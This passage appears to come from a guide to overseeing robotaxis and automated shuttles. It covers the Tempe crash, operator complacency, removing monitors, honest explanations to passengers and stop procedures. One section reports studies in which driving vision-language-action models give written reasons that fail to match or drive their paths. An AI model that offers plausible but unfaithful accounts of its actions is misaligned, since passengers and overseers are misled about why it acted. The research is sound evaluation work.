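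When Tesla's robotaxis started in Austin in June 2025, a monitor sat in the front passenger seat, while its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area had a safety driver behind the wheel, according to InsideEVs (2026). The monitors had what Hawkins, a transport journalist at The Verge, calls a kill switch for emergencies. A monitor can use such a switch to stop the car, but not to steer around a cyclist or pull out of a lorry's way.

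Many automated shuttles have no driver's seat. The attendant has a stop button and a hand-held controller for driving the shuttle manually. In Las Vegas in November 2017, a lorry reversed slowly into a shuttle that had already stopped. Backing the shuttle up a few metres might have avoided the collision, but the attendant's controller was in a storage compartment.

| Arrangement | Controls within reach | In the last seconds | Passengers |
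|---|---|---|---|
| Driver at the wheel, alone | Steering wheel and pedals | Can brake, steer or accelerate | Short answers only while moving |
| Driver plus a second employee | The same, for the driver | The same, and the second employee may call out a hazard | The second employee can give them full attention |
| Monitor in the passenger seat | Stop control | Can stop the car but not steer it | Within easy talking distance, which is a temptation |
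| Shuttle attendant | Stop button, hand controller | Can stop; can move the shuttle only with the controller in hand | Easy to help, often with the attendant's back to the road |

An operating company should choose between these based on which collisions the operator must be able to prevent. Stopping is nearly always enough on a campus at 10 mph, but a sudden stop on a fast road can cause a rear-end crash, so the operator needs a steering wheel there.

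### The Tempe crash

Controls within reach don't help an operator who is looking elsewhere. At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental ADS was driving itself along a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was walking across the road with a bicycle. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data and cameras to reconstruct what followed.

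The ADS detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and finally a bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its history of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay put or travel along the next lane. Its developers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The ADS detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because the company feared that false alarms would cause needless hard braking. The operator was meant to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her when it began. An alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg. The ADS then planned a gentle slowdown, since Uber had not designed it to brake fully when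 braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's design switched it off whenever the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank commands from both. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved, assuming perfect sensors. With Volvo's braking on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

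The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before impact. On the previous loop, about 23 minutes earlier, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same road without incident. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode since her training, so she had plenty of experience of the car driving without her help.

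The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. An operator who waits one second to see whether the ADS will brake loses up to half of that time. Companies should therefore teach operators to brake when they would have braked in their own car, without waiting for the ADS. The Didcot trainer taught something similar, "if in doubt, take back control". One of his drivers nonetheless got used to letting the minibus wander until it began to cross the white line, which may be tolerable at 20 mph with no other traffic but is a bad habit to take onto a faster road.

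### Who answered for it

About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two to one. The second person had sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber gave that work to the driver, on a new tablet with simpler controls, and could then put more cars on the road. The change removed a second observer and gave the remaining operator an official reason to look away from the road. Other companies, including Cruise, kept two people, according to Fortune (2019).

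Uber also had a camera pointing at each operator but rarely watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Finding that many violations with so few checks should have worried its managers. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, and she had received a performance reward a few months earlier.

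The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's light regulation of testing. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but in 2020 they charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

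This case is harder than most of those Elish calls moral crumple zones, because Vasquez could have prevented the death. She had a brake pedal and enough time, and she would have had the information she needed if she had been watching. But Uber's managers also had information, from 18 breaches and a camera in every car, and they had months to act on it.

Uber changed most of these arrangements before it resumed testing in December 2018. It put two people in each car again, left Volvo's emergency braking switched on, and stopped suppressing its own. A new camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Nobody could spend more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat, and a break was compulsory after two. Uber also restricted its testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The chime is probably the most useful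 change for other companies to copy, because it alerts the driver during the lapse, whereas reviewing the recordings the next morning could not have prevented Herzberg's death.

### How long people can keep watching

The NTSB describes Vasquez's distraction as typical of automation complacency, which means watching an automated system too little because it seldom fails. Its investigators cite research going back to 1982 that found people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. The operator therefore becomes less reliable as the ADS improves.

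Suppose an ADS misses a dangerous hazard once in 1,000 hours and the operator catches nine out of ten of those misses. One hazard then gets past both every 10,000 hours. Engineers then make the ADS ten times better, so that it misses one hazard in 10,000 hours. If the operator, who now almost never has to act, catches only half of those misses, one hazard gets past both every 20,000 hours. In this invented example, the service becomes twice as safe, although the company may have expected it to become ten times as safe.

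Attention also fades within a single drive. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had people watch for hazards from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. Participants detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on. Flower and colleagues cite earlier research in which the drop came at about 15 minutes. The first Didcot route took 12 minutes, with a short pause after each circuit. Three of the drivers reported taking over two to four times per circuit, in addition to the places where they always had to. Flower and colleagues suspect that the minibus's shortcomings helped the drivers do their job better than they would have with a perfect vehicle.

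People need time to take control, even after a clear prompt. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when the car prompted them. The median takeover time was about 4.5 seconds when they had been watching the road and about 6 when they had been reading a magazine, and the slowest took more than 20. The drivers weren't facing an emergency, and people react faster when they see one. But an onboard operator often gets no prompt and has to recognise the emergency first.

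These results favour short turns at the wheel, but the Didcot drivers disliked them. They began with two-hour turns, changed to one hour because the work felt intense, and went back to two within four days. Most of them thought longer turns would be fine, since they were used to driving for four hours. However, people are poor judges of their own attention. A company can check operators' attention by comparing where they look in the first and last half-hour of a turn. It can also test their reactions at the end of a shift, on a closed track because testing in traffic would be unsafe.

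### When the vehicle brakes hard

Uber had reason to fear false alarms. An ADS that brakes hard for a shadow can hurt the people inside, and many passengers on buses and shuttles are standing or have no seat belt. In Columbus, Ohio, in February 2020, a passenger fell from her seat when an EasyMile shuttle stopped suddenly from about 7 mph. Hitting something at that speed is about as hard as falling half a metre, which is enough to break an older person's wrist or hip. NHTSA suspended passenger service on the company's shuttles in the United States, and EasyMile added seat belts and warnings about sudden stops before the shuttles carried passengers again.

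The Didcot drivers dealt with the same problem by taking over early. They also found that dismissing the icons on the control screen in the wrong order could make the minibus brake harshly. They reported the fault, and the developer corrected it.

Programming the ADS to brake less readily would spare passengers, but the Tempe crash showed that it can endanger people outside. Belts and seats allow the ADS to brake hard when it has to, so they protect pedestrians too. They only work if people use them, so before every departure the attendant should check that everyone is seated, belted or holding on, and keep the vehicle still until they are. After a hard stop, the attendant should secure the vehicle and then ask each passenger about injuries before it moves again. The attendant should report the stop even if everyone feels fine, because pain may come later and because the engineers need to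 know that the vehicle braked unnecessarily.

### Deciding that the operator can leave

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised in September, October, November and December 2025 that the monitors in its robotaxis would be gone by the end of the year, according to Electrek, a news site on electric vehicles. A date is a bad criterion for removing them because it doesn't depend on how the cars perform. Electrek had also counted at least eight crashes involving the robotaxis by then. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes the monitors prevented, so this count doesn't show that they were useless.

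Claims Journal's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reported that passengers in Austin began riding without a monitor on 22 January 2026, in "a few" cars at first. Employees followed in chase cars, according to The Drive (2026). A chase car brings help to passengers quickly, but its crew cannot prevent a collision unless they have a remote stop control.

By August the monitors seemed to have gone altogether, though *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported this only as a possibility. The evidence came from a crowdsourced project that logged 170 rides in 54 cars over two weeks, all without a monitor, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. If those rides were a random sample, up to about 1.7% of all rides could still have had a monitor. The same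 report describes a passenger's video of a car driving through a line of plastic bollards that had stood there since at least February 2024. Some of the monitors' work may have moved to Tesla's remote staff. Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest crash reports to NHTSA, in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*.

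It is better to decide from the operator's takeovers, though a raw count is misleading. Many takeovers at Didcot were for comfort or to avoid delaying traffic, so including them makes the ADS look worse than it is. Others may have hidden a serious mistake the ADS was about to make. The company should replay every takeover in simulation, much as Volvo replayed the Tempe crash, and count those where the vehicle would have hit something or broken a safety rule if the operator had done nothing. It also has to search the recordings for hazards that both the ADS and the operator missed and that caused no harm only by luck.

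Even a perfect record is weak evidence until it covers many trips. Suppose a company runs ten automated buses that each make 40 trips a day. To be 95% confident that fewer than one trip in 10,000 needs the operator, the company must complete about 30,000 trips in a row without a needed takeover, which would take 75 days. At a rate of one in 10,000, the ten buses would still have such an event every 25 days on average, with nobody on board to deal with it. Trips alone can't show that a service is safe enough, so the company also needs simulations and track tests of rare events, and an estimate of how bad each missed event would be. A major software update or a new stretch of road weakens the earlier evidence, and the operator should come back until the company has tested the change.

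The company must also check that someone or something else can do what the operator did. If the only protection against an undetected roadworks site was an operator who could brake, a remote assistant who waits for requests doesn't replace that protection.

### Handing over the passenger duties

Driving statistics don't cover the help operators give passengers who use wheelchairs or faint. The company should list everything operators do for passengers in an ordinary month and reassign each task.

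| Duty of the onboard operator | Possible new holder |
|---|---|
| Check that people are seated and belted before departure | Seat and belt sensors, with a rider-support agent watching the cabin if they disagree |
| Answer questions about stops and delays | Rider-support agent |
| Notice illness, threats or a child left behind | Rider-support agent with a cabin camera; other passengers, using the help button |
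| Ask about injuries after hard braking | Rider-support agent, in a call that the vehicle starts automatically |
| Lead people out of a dangerous vehicle | Rider-support agent by voice until a field crew or the emergency services arrive |
| Help a wheelchair user board and secure the chair | Staff at the stop, or an employee who still rides along |
| Clean the sensors and report damage | Depot staff between trips |

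A trial before the operator leaves the vehicle would show whether the people taking over the operator's duties can cope. For several weeks, the operator stays on board and supervises the driving, but passengers who need help use the help button, and the operator steps in only if someone could be hurt. The company learns how many calls to expect, how long passengers wait, and which passengers can't use the button at all.

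Securing a wheelchair is the hardest task on the list because someone must fasten the straps in person. A service that must provide this help and has no staff at its stops should keep an employee on board even after the ADS no longer needs a supervisor. That employee would need no driving controls beyond a stop button and could look after passengers for the whole trip.

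## Explaining the vehicle's behaviour to passengers accurately

Without an onboard operator, passengers lose the person they would have asked why the vehicle has stopped. The 2021 design study *How can design help enhance trust calibration in public autonomous vehicles?* lists directions, the reasons for delays and emergency guidance among the things passengers lose without a driver. *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) describes riders who experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes. When a rider presses the help button, a rider-support agent has to answer within seconds, using whatever the screen shows.

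### What the person speaking can know

The most direct source for an explanation is a status code, a short label such as "obstacle ahead" that the ADS sends with its reports. The code comes from the software that made the decision, so it is usually close to the real reason for the car's behaviour. But it records what the ADS detected, which may differ from what is on the road. If the ADS brakes for a plastic bag it has classified as a rock, "obstacle ahead" correctly explains the braking but misdescribes the road. The agent should say "the car detected an obstacle", not "there's an obstacle in the road".

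A code also can't cover causes outside the vehicle's software. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stood still at junctions with dead traffic lights. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance* quotes Waymo as saying that its cars can cross such junctions but sometimes check with remote staff first, and that a "concentrated spike" of these requests caused a backlog. A code for a dead signal would have been true, and a camera would have shown the dark lamps, but neither would have shown the queue for remote staff, which was part of the reason for the long wait. The agent could have known about that queue only from the control centre.

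A live camera view may not show why the car behaved as it did, because the cause may already be gone. If a cyclist swerves in front of the car and rides off, an agent who joins ten seconds later sees an empty road. A cabin camera can also fail to show the most important fact, such as whether a passenger is breathing. *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that when the remote assistant can't tell whether an unresponsive passenger is breathing, dispatchers in Austin treat the case as a possible heart attack.

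The planned path shows where the car is due to go but not why. A path that curves left around a parked van may do so because of the van, a closed lane on the map or a turn at the next junction. The ADS may also replace the path before the agent has finished describing it.

Some agents may one day have a text summary, such as "Slowing for a pedestrian", that a language model writes from the vehicle's data. It needs the most caution because it reads like a reason even when nothing connects it to the cause. An agent with none of these sources can only guess. An agent who has taken hundreds of calls knows that most stops are for traffic, and the guess "it's probably traffic" will be right often enough to become a habit.

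Onboard operators can see the road and feel the brakes, but they don't know what the ADS has detected either. At Didcot, for instance, the control screen could cause harsh braking that operators could not have explained by looking through the windscreen.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of the vehicle's behaviour is faithful if it matches what caused that behaviour, and plausible if it sounds right to the listener. An explanation can be both, but the difficult cases are plausible and false.

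Suppose a robotaxi stops just before a crossing on a wet night. A woman is standing on the kerb, looking at her phone. The ADS has mistaken the reflection of a shop sign for an object in the road, but the agent's screen shows "Stopped for pedestrian". The agent reads this out, and the passenger sees the woman and is satisfied. When she walks away and the car still doesn't move, the passenger doesn't know what to expect. The company may also never learn about the reflection, because the stop looks sensible in its records.

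Engineers can find the cause of a stop by replaying the recording with one thing removed at a time. If the car still stops without the woman but drives on without the reflection, the reflection caused the stop. They also have to remove things in combination. If a red light and a pedestrian would each have stopped the car, it still stops when either one is removed, and an engineer who tested them only separately could conclude that neither mattered.

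*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) turns this idea into a definition. An object is active if removing it throughout the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. It is dormant if it has no effect now but could have one within half a second through a single realistic change, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. Anything else in view is a distractor. The woman with the phone is dormant. Agents are likely to blame dormant objects wrongly, because such objects would have been good reasons to stop. Taken literally, the definition repeats the careless engineer's mistake, since it would class neither the red light nor the pedestrian as active.

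### Explanations that language models generate

Several research groups now build vision-language-action models for driving, which take in camera images, write some reasoning in words and then produce a path for the car. The path need not depend on the written reasoning, so showing that reasoning to passengers may not explain what the car does. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that some designs produce the text and the path separately, both from the same visual features. Developers have a practical reason to do this, because long reasoning in words is too slow for real-time driving.

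Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four driving vision-language-action models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They edited each model's reasoning, for instance by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording, then divided the result by the effect of blanking the cameras. They also checked whether the direction in the unedited reasoning matched the side on which the path ended. The table gives results for the three models they ran on the same 349 real driving events. The two percentages on the right are calculated from their figures.

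| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Effect of rewriting the decision | Effect of deleting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 scenes (89%) | 10% | 26% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 19% | Under 1% |

AutoVLA's text usually gave the right direction, yet deleting the text moved the path more than changing its meaning did. The text and the path may both follow the navigation instruction that the model receives, so the text can correctly describe what the car does without being the reason for it. Nvidia's two Alpamayo models responded somewhat more to changes in meaning, but their stated direction predicted the actual side no better than chance. That comparison is rough, because a car that moves slightly left around a lorry and then returns to its lane may end up on neither side. However, this does not easily explain why the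 median difference between the Alpamayo-1.5 paths labelled "left" and those labelled "right" was only one centimetre.

In another test, Manalu and colleagues edited the camera images to erase the object a model had named as its reason. The new explanations never treated the erased object as present, but the new paths did not always match them. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed from nudging right around a stopped lorry to nudging left because of another vehicle, while its path stayed about the same.

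Models also do badly when researchers ask them directly about causes. Chembu and colleagues put 7,285 questions, most of them yes-or-no, to 13 models. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered better did not produce better paths. The answer key is partly a matter of judgement, since a language model drafted the analysis of each scene and human reviewers corrected 46% of the drafts.

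One explanation for the mismatch is that a model can detect a hazard without using that information to decide how to drive. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites earlier work in which driving software hardly changed its plan when researchers badly corrupted the images, but changed it a lot when they altered the car's recorded speed. If such software reports that it is slowing for a cyclist, the cyclist may be real but have had little effect on the decision to slow down.

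These experiments used recorded or edited scenes and research models, so they don't measure what any robotaxi company's software would write. A company that wants to show generated text to its agents should run the same tests on its own system. Until the text passes, agents can use it as a hint about where to look, but should not give it to passengers as the reason for the vehicle's behaviour. If the ADS picks its speed by comparing separate limits, such as the speed limit, the gap to the car ahead and a detected object, a simpler option is to log which limit was lowest and base the agent's message directly on that log. This is much harder with a single neural network that turns images directly into a path.

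### What wrong explanations do to passengers

Early research concerned drivers who could still take over. In 2015, Koo and colleagues compared messages about what a simulated car was doing with messages about why it was doing it. According to the summary in *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024), people drove most safely when they heard both, but preferred hearing only why.

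Kaufman and colleagues then tested what happens when the messages are wrong. They showed 232 people in the United States short videos of a simulated automated car, in which a dashboard text and a synthetic voice explained each manoeuvre. Every participant saw nine scenes, each in three versions. The car drove well and identically in all three, but the message changed. One message was accurate, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another gave the right action but the wrong reason, naming a cyclist instead of the pedestrian. The third got both wrong, describing the braking car as merging right.

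| Rating | Accurate | Wrong "why" | Wrong "what" and "why" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rather rely on the car than drive | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

The fall in confidence is the most important result, because the driving had not changed. After allowing for differences between people and scenes, the researchers estimated that confidence fell by 1.46 points when the message gave a wrong reason and by 2.29 points when it also gave the wrong action. It fell by almost another half point if doing what the message described would have made the car crash. The loss of confidence seems to have been limited to the particular scene, since participants' general trust in automated vehicles was about the same after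 the experiment as before.

The participants were mostly young women, with a mean age under 24, who watched videos instead of riding in a car. They saw the same scene three times with different messages, which made the mistakes easy to spot. A passenger looking at a phone could miss such a mistake and keep trusting a car that has misjudged the road. The experiment had no version without an explanation, so it can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than no explanation or "I don't know". *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports the same means from the same experiment, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

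### When to speak

In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) studied the timing of announcements with 41 people aged 19 to 30, who rode as passengers in virtual reality. On one set of rides, a recorded voice announced each of six events immediately. On the other, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and whether the passenger was watching the road or using a phone.

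With the selective voice, the average interruption rating fell from 3.71 to 2.14 on a scale from 1 to 7, a large effect by the usual conventions (1.07). People found the selective timing slightly more appropriate (5.09 against 4.50, an effect of 0.38) but less useful (3.71 against 4.51, an effect of 1.17). Trust did not change. The difference in appropriateness is weak evidence of better timing, because interruption ratings for the message about an approaching emergency vehicle differed by 0.56 points even though that message was identical on both sets of rides.

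The results for individual events are more helpful to a company writing its own rules. Participants found messages about a blocked drop-off point or a later arrival more appropriate when the car waited 20 seconds to give them, and not significantly less useful. Saying nothing when the car stopped for a pedestrian cut the usefulness rating from 4.71 to 2.39, even though participants were watching the road and could see the pedestrian. One said that a message "confirms that the car noticed the event too." People who already trusted automated vehicles liked the selective voice much better than people who didn't (a correlation of 0.79 for appropriateness), so passengers should be able to choose how much they hear.

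Staying silent about visible events also assumes that the passenger can see them. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision people, who already entrust their safety to others every day, and concludes that timely explanations and consistent behaviour are critical to their confidence. A blind passenger needs to hear why the car has stopped at a crossing, and can't check whether the explanation is true.

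### A live person on the line

These experiments used synthetic or recorded voices. Neither Kaufman and colleagues nor Hamid and colleagues tested a live operator who reads the vehicle's data and explains it, and published tests of that arrangement are hard to find. Anyone writing a script for rider-support agents therefore has to extrapolate from experiments like these.

Passengers who can see that an agent is wrong will probably lose confidence, as they did with the synthetic voice. They may blame the agent rather than the car, which would protect their view of the driving but make them less likely to follow the agent's next instruction. Unlike a recording, an agent can take a follow-up question, admit to not knowing, or notice that the passenger sounds ill. But a warm human voice may also make a wrong guess more convincing. Nobody can tell from the present evidence which effect is larger.

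A large operating company could cheaply test whether agents should give passengers the likely reason for an ordinary delay or admit that the reason is unknown. It could randomly assign calls about such delays to one script or the other. Afterwards, it should ask passengers what they thought was happening, what they would have done in an emergency and how satisfied they were. If it measured only satisfaction, agents who guess confidently would score well.

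### Reassurance and accuracy

A frightened passenger may open a door into moving traffic, so keeping people calm is part of keeping them safe. In a survey of 30 people for *What's Happening* (2025), 21 felt uneasy when they couldn't understand what an automated vehicle was doing, and 27 believed explanations would significantly increase their trust. The group was small, and its members were predicting their own feelings. They were also asking for an explanation, which is different from asking for comfort.

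Comforting guesses are dangerous because passengers act on them. Suppose a robotaxi on a freeway is heading for a line of cones, and the agent, who has no information about them, tells the passenger that the car has seen the roadworks. The passenger then has a reason not to press the button to pull over. On some rides, the passenger is the only person who can see the danger, so false reassurance removes the last check. Non-experts are also poor at catching such errors. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study of another kind of AI system in which people tended to believe wrong explanations.

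Reassurance and accuracy conflict less often than companies may fear, because an agent can comfort a passenger with true statements such as "I'm staying on the line." The agent usually can't check whether "You're perfectly safe" is true, since that depends on the road, the car and the software. When reassurance and accuracy do conflict, accuracy should come first, because the passenger may have to act on what the agent says. Agents can still leave out details that would change neither what the passenger does nor what the passenger would agree to, such as how many other cars had the same fault that week.

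### What to say

A short message in a fixed order helps an agent under pressure. It should cover five points:

1. What the agent observes, and from which source.
2. What the agent doesn't know.
3. What the car or the staff will do next.
4. What the passenger should do now.
5. When the agent will speak again.

If the passenger has to act immediately, the fourth point comes first and the rest can wait. Otherwise the message should take less than half a minute, or about 70 words at an ordinary speaking pace. The agent must be able to control the time promised for the next update. An agent can promise to call back in three minutes, but can't promise that a field crew will arrive in five. In Wuhan, a screen told passengers that a crew would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's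 Wuhan* (2026). The agent should call back on time even if there is no news.

The first two points depend on the source, and the agent can make the limits of each source clear in a few words.

| Source | Honest wording |
|---|---|
| Status code | "The car reports an object ahead." |
| Camera | "I can see a van in front of you. I don't know if that's why we stopped." |
| Planned path | "The car is planning to turn left, but that could change." |
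| Generated summary | Nothing, until the agent has checked it against another source |
| No information | "I don't know why it stopped. I'm asking the team that can see more." |

The last answer works only if that team replies. An operating company can ask remote assistants to write one line when they close a request, such as "Lane blocked by lorry, car going round it", and show the agent that line and the time it was written. For passengers who can't see, the agent should describe positions relative to the passenger, such as "the pavement is on your right", and avoid pointing to things outside.

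### Three conversations

The first conversation takes place on a shuttle that brakes hard on an empty road. The attendant was looking ahead and saw nothing.

- Poor: "Sorry about that. Someone must have run out in front of us."
- Better: "The shuttle braked hard. I was watching the road and didn't see anything there, so I don't know why yet. We're staying here while I check on everyone. Please keep your seats, and tell me if anything hurts, even a little. I'll let you know before we move, or in two minutes if we're still here."

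Other passengers were looking out too, and some of them know that nobody ran out. The attendant may also repeat the invented pedestrian in their report, which could hide a fault in the software. The better version doesn't blame a sensor, because the attendant doesn't know whether one failed.

In the second conversation, a robotaxi has been stopped at a junction for four minutes during a power cut. The agent's screen shows that the car has sent a request and that 40 others are ahead of it.

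- Poor: "The car's just being careful. You'll be on your way in a moment."
- Better: "The traffic lights here are out, and the car is waiting for one of our staff to check the junction. They have a long queue, and I can't tell you how long it'll take. The car will stay here until they answer. Please stay inside with your belt on, and press the help button if anything worries you. I'll speak to you again in three minutes."

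The explanation "just being careful" is plausible and partly true, but it hides the queue, which the passenger needs to know about to decide whether to call someone or cancel an appointment. "In a moment" will be false within a minute. The passenger will then be less likely to believe the next message, which might be about getting out of the vehicle.

The third passenger is in a robotaxi that keeps circling a car park, as one did in Scottsdale. The agent can see the robotaxi's position on a map and, under the authority table for the invented Californian service, can order it to stop.

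- Poor: "It's a small glitch with the route. It should sort itself out."
- Better: "I can see on the map that the car has gone round three times. I don't know why, and I can't steer it from here. I'm telling it to stop at the next safe place. Please keep your belt on until it has stopped. After that you can get out, or I can send another car. I'll stay on the line until you've decided."

Calling a fault a "glitch" sounds like a diagnosis but doesn't explain it, and the agent has no grounds for predicting that the fault will end. An agent who can't stop the car should say so at once and tell the passenger to press the button to pull over. No wording can make up for the agent's lack of power, so a company that hears its agents apologise for the same thing every week should change the authority table rather than the script.

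### Telling passengers that a remote person is involved

Passengers in most robotaxis can't tell when a remote assistant has answered a request from the car, and Motional wants to keep it that way. There are decent arguments for not telling them. The ADS keeps driving, most answers concern small matters, and constant announcements would be as tiring as the voice that commented on every event in the timing experiment. Waymo also says its cars resolve most requests before anyone replies, so a message such as "asking our staff for help" would often announce a request that made no difference.

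The case for telling passengers is stronger when a person's answer changes the ride. Passengers may object to a stranger watching them through a cabin camera, but they can do so only if they know about it. They may also have information the assistant needs, such as that a branch is about to fall, and are more likely to offer it if they know someone is listening. Saying nothing can also let rumours spread, such as the unconfirmed claim that a remote operator took over Slade's car on Highway 101. A clear notice on the screen would have helped to settle whether that happened.

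Disclosure can also mislead passengers. Many who hear that "our team is monitoring your ride" will imagine someone watching the road who could hit the brakes. At a company whose assistants only answer requests, nobody has that role, and passengers who believe otherwise may not press the stop button when they should. The notice should therefore state what staff can't do as well as what they can.

The wording can follow the distinctions between assistance, intervention and driving. Tener and Lanir designed their operator's screen to show at all times who controls the vehicle, with the labels "Vehicle", "Remote Assistant" and "Remote Driver". A passenger's screen could show the same information in plainer words:

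- When an assistant's answer sends the car past an obstacle or through a junction: "A member of staff has advised the car. The car is still driving itself."
- When someone orders a stop: "A member of staff has told the car to stop. It is looking for a safe place."
- When someone steers from a distance: "A member of staff is now driving this car remotely, at low speed."

None of the experiments above tested whether such notices make passengers trust the car more or less, so a company can't base its policy on the expected effect on trust. A sensible policy starts with a short statement in the app before the first ride, covering who may advise the car, what they can see and hear, and whether anyone watches continuously. During the ride, the screen should show a notice only when a person's decision changes what the car does. A passenger who asks "Is someone driving this?" should get a direct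 answer from an agent who has checked.

Remote driving requires more than a notice. The passenger should be told about it before the car moves, and may prefer to get out first if the car has stopped somewhere safe.

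## Helping passengers when the vehicle stops, crashes or they do not respond

Passengers whose car has stopped at a quiet kerb can get out without much help. If it has stopped in the middle lane of a fast road, someone at the operating company has to tell them whether to stay inside or get out. The same person may have to call an ambulance and arrange for the car to be moved, perhaps while dozens of other passengers are calling about the same fault.

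### A safe stop in an unsafe place

An ADS brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition on the assumption that a stopped vehicle is less likely to hit anything. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Stopping Fails* that this also relies on other road users adapting to the stationary vehicle. They usually can on a side street, but at 50 mph a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 70 metres to stop. If the van ahead swerves round a stopped robotaxi at the last moment, the driver behind may have only 40 metres.

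Tandon and colleagues list cases in which stopped vehicles caused problems. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. In 2024, several pulled over because of a storm in Austin and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, one obstructed an ambulance near a fatal shooting in Austin until first responders steered it away by hand. The list draws on news reports, a hearing, a city agency and a court case, and also includes a delivery robot, so it can't show how often stops cause problems.

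They recommend letting people guide the vehicle's planning during an incident. This would help a car that is waiting in a bad place for an answer, but not one that has lost its connection, so the developer must also program the ADS to keep looking for a shoulder or side street for as long as it can still drive safely.

### The order of work

Staff work faster after an unplanned stop if they follow a fixed order. This one suits the invented Californian service from the authority table:

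1. **Make contact.** The car opens a voice line as soon as it stops unexpectedly, and the rider-support agent asks whether anyone is hurt. In Germany, the technical supervisor has to contact the occupants anyway.
2. **Judge the danger outside.** The agent checks the outside cameras for traffic, smoke and water, and asks what the passengers can see.
3. **Tell passengers to stay or leave.** The agent gives one clear instruction and says when the next update will come.
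4. **Control the doors.** The agent unlocks them and says which side to use. The inside handle works throughout, because the agent may be wrong or the line may fail.
5. **Move the car or send staff.** An incident responder does both at once, and calls the field crew back if the car gets going.
6. **Call the emergency services.** If someone is hurt, the car is on fire or it stands in fast traffic, this call comes first and a colleague makes it while the agent keeps talking.
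7. **Hand over.** The agent stays on the line until a police officer, paramedic or crew member has taken charge, and tells that person how many people are on board, who is hurt and whether the car could still move.

The third step is the hardest, and it depends mostly on where the car is.

| Where the car has stopped | What to tell passengers |
|---|---|
| At a kerb or in a car park | They can leave on the side away from traffic |
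| On a hard shoulder | Leave on the side away from traffic and wait behind the barrier, if they can walk there safely |
| In a live lane with traffic on both sides | Stay in, with belts on, until someone has stopped the traffic |
| On a level crossing | Leave at once and get well clear of the track |
| Anywhere, with fire, smoke or rising water | Leave at once by the safest door |

When a robotaxi stops in a live lane, the passenger is in danger whether they stay inside or get out. A car may hit the robotaxi from behind, but a belted passenger has much better protection than someone on foot between moving lorries. The agent can't remove the danger remotely, so the most useful thing the company can do is get the police to close the lane. Some passengers also can't leave when told to. An agent who knows that a passenger uses a wheelchair should tell the emergency services in the first call.

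### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

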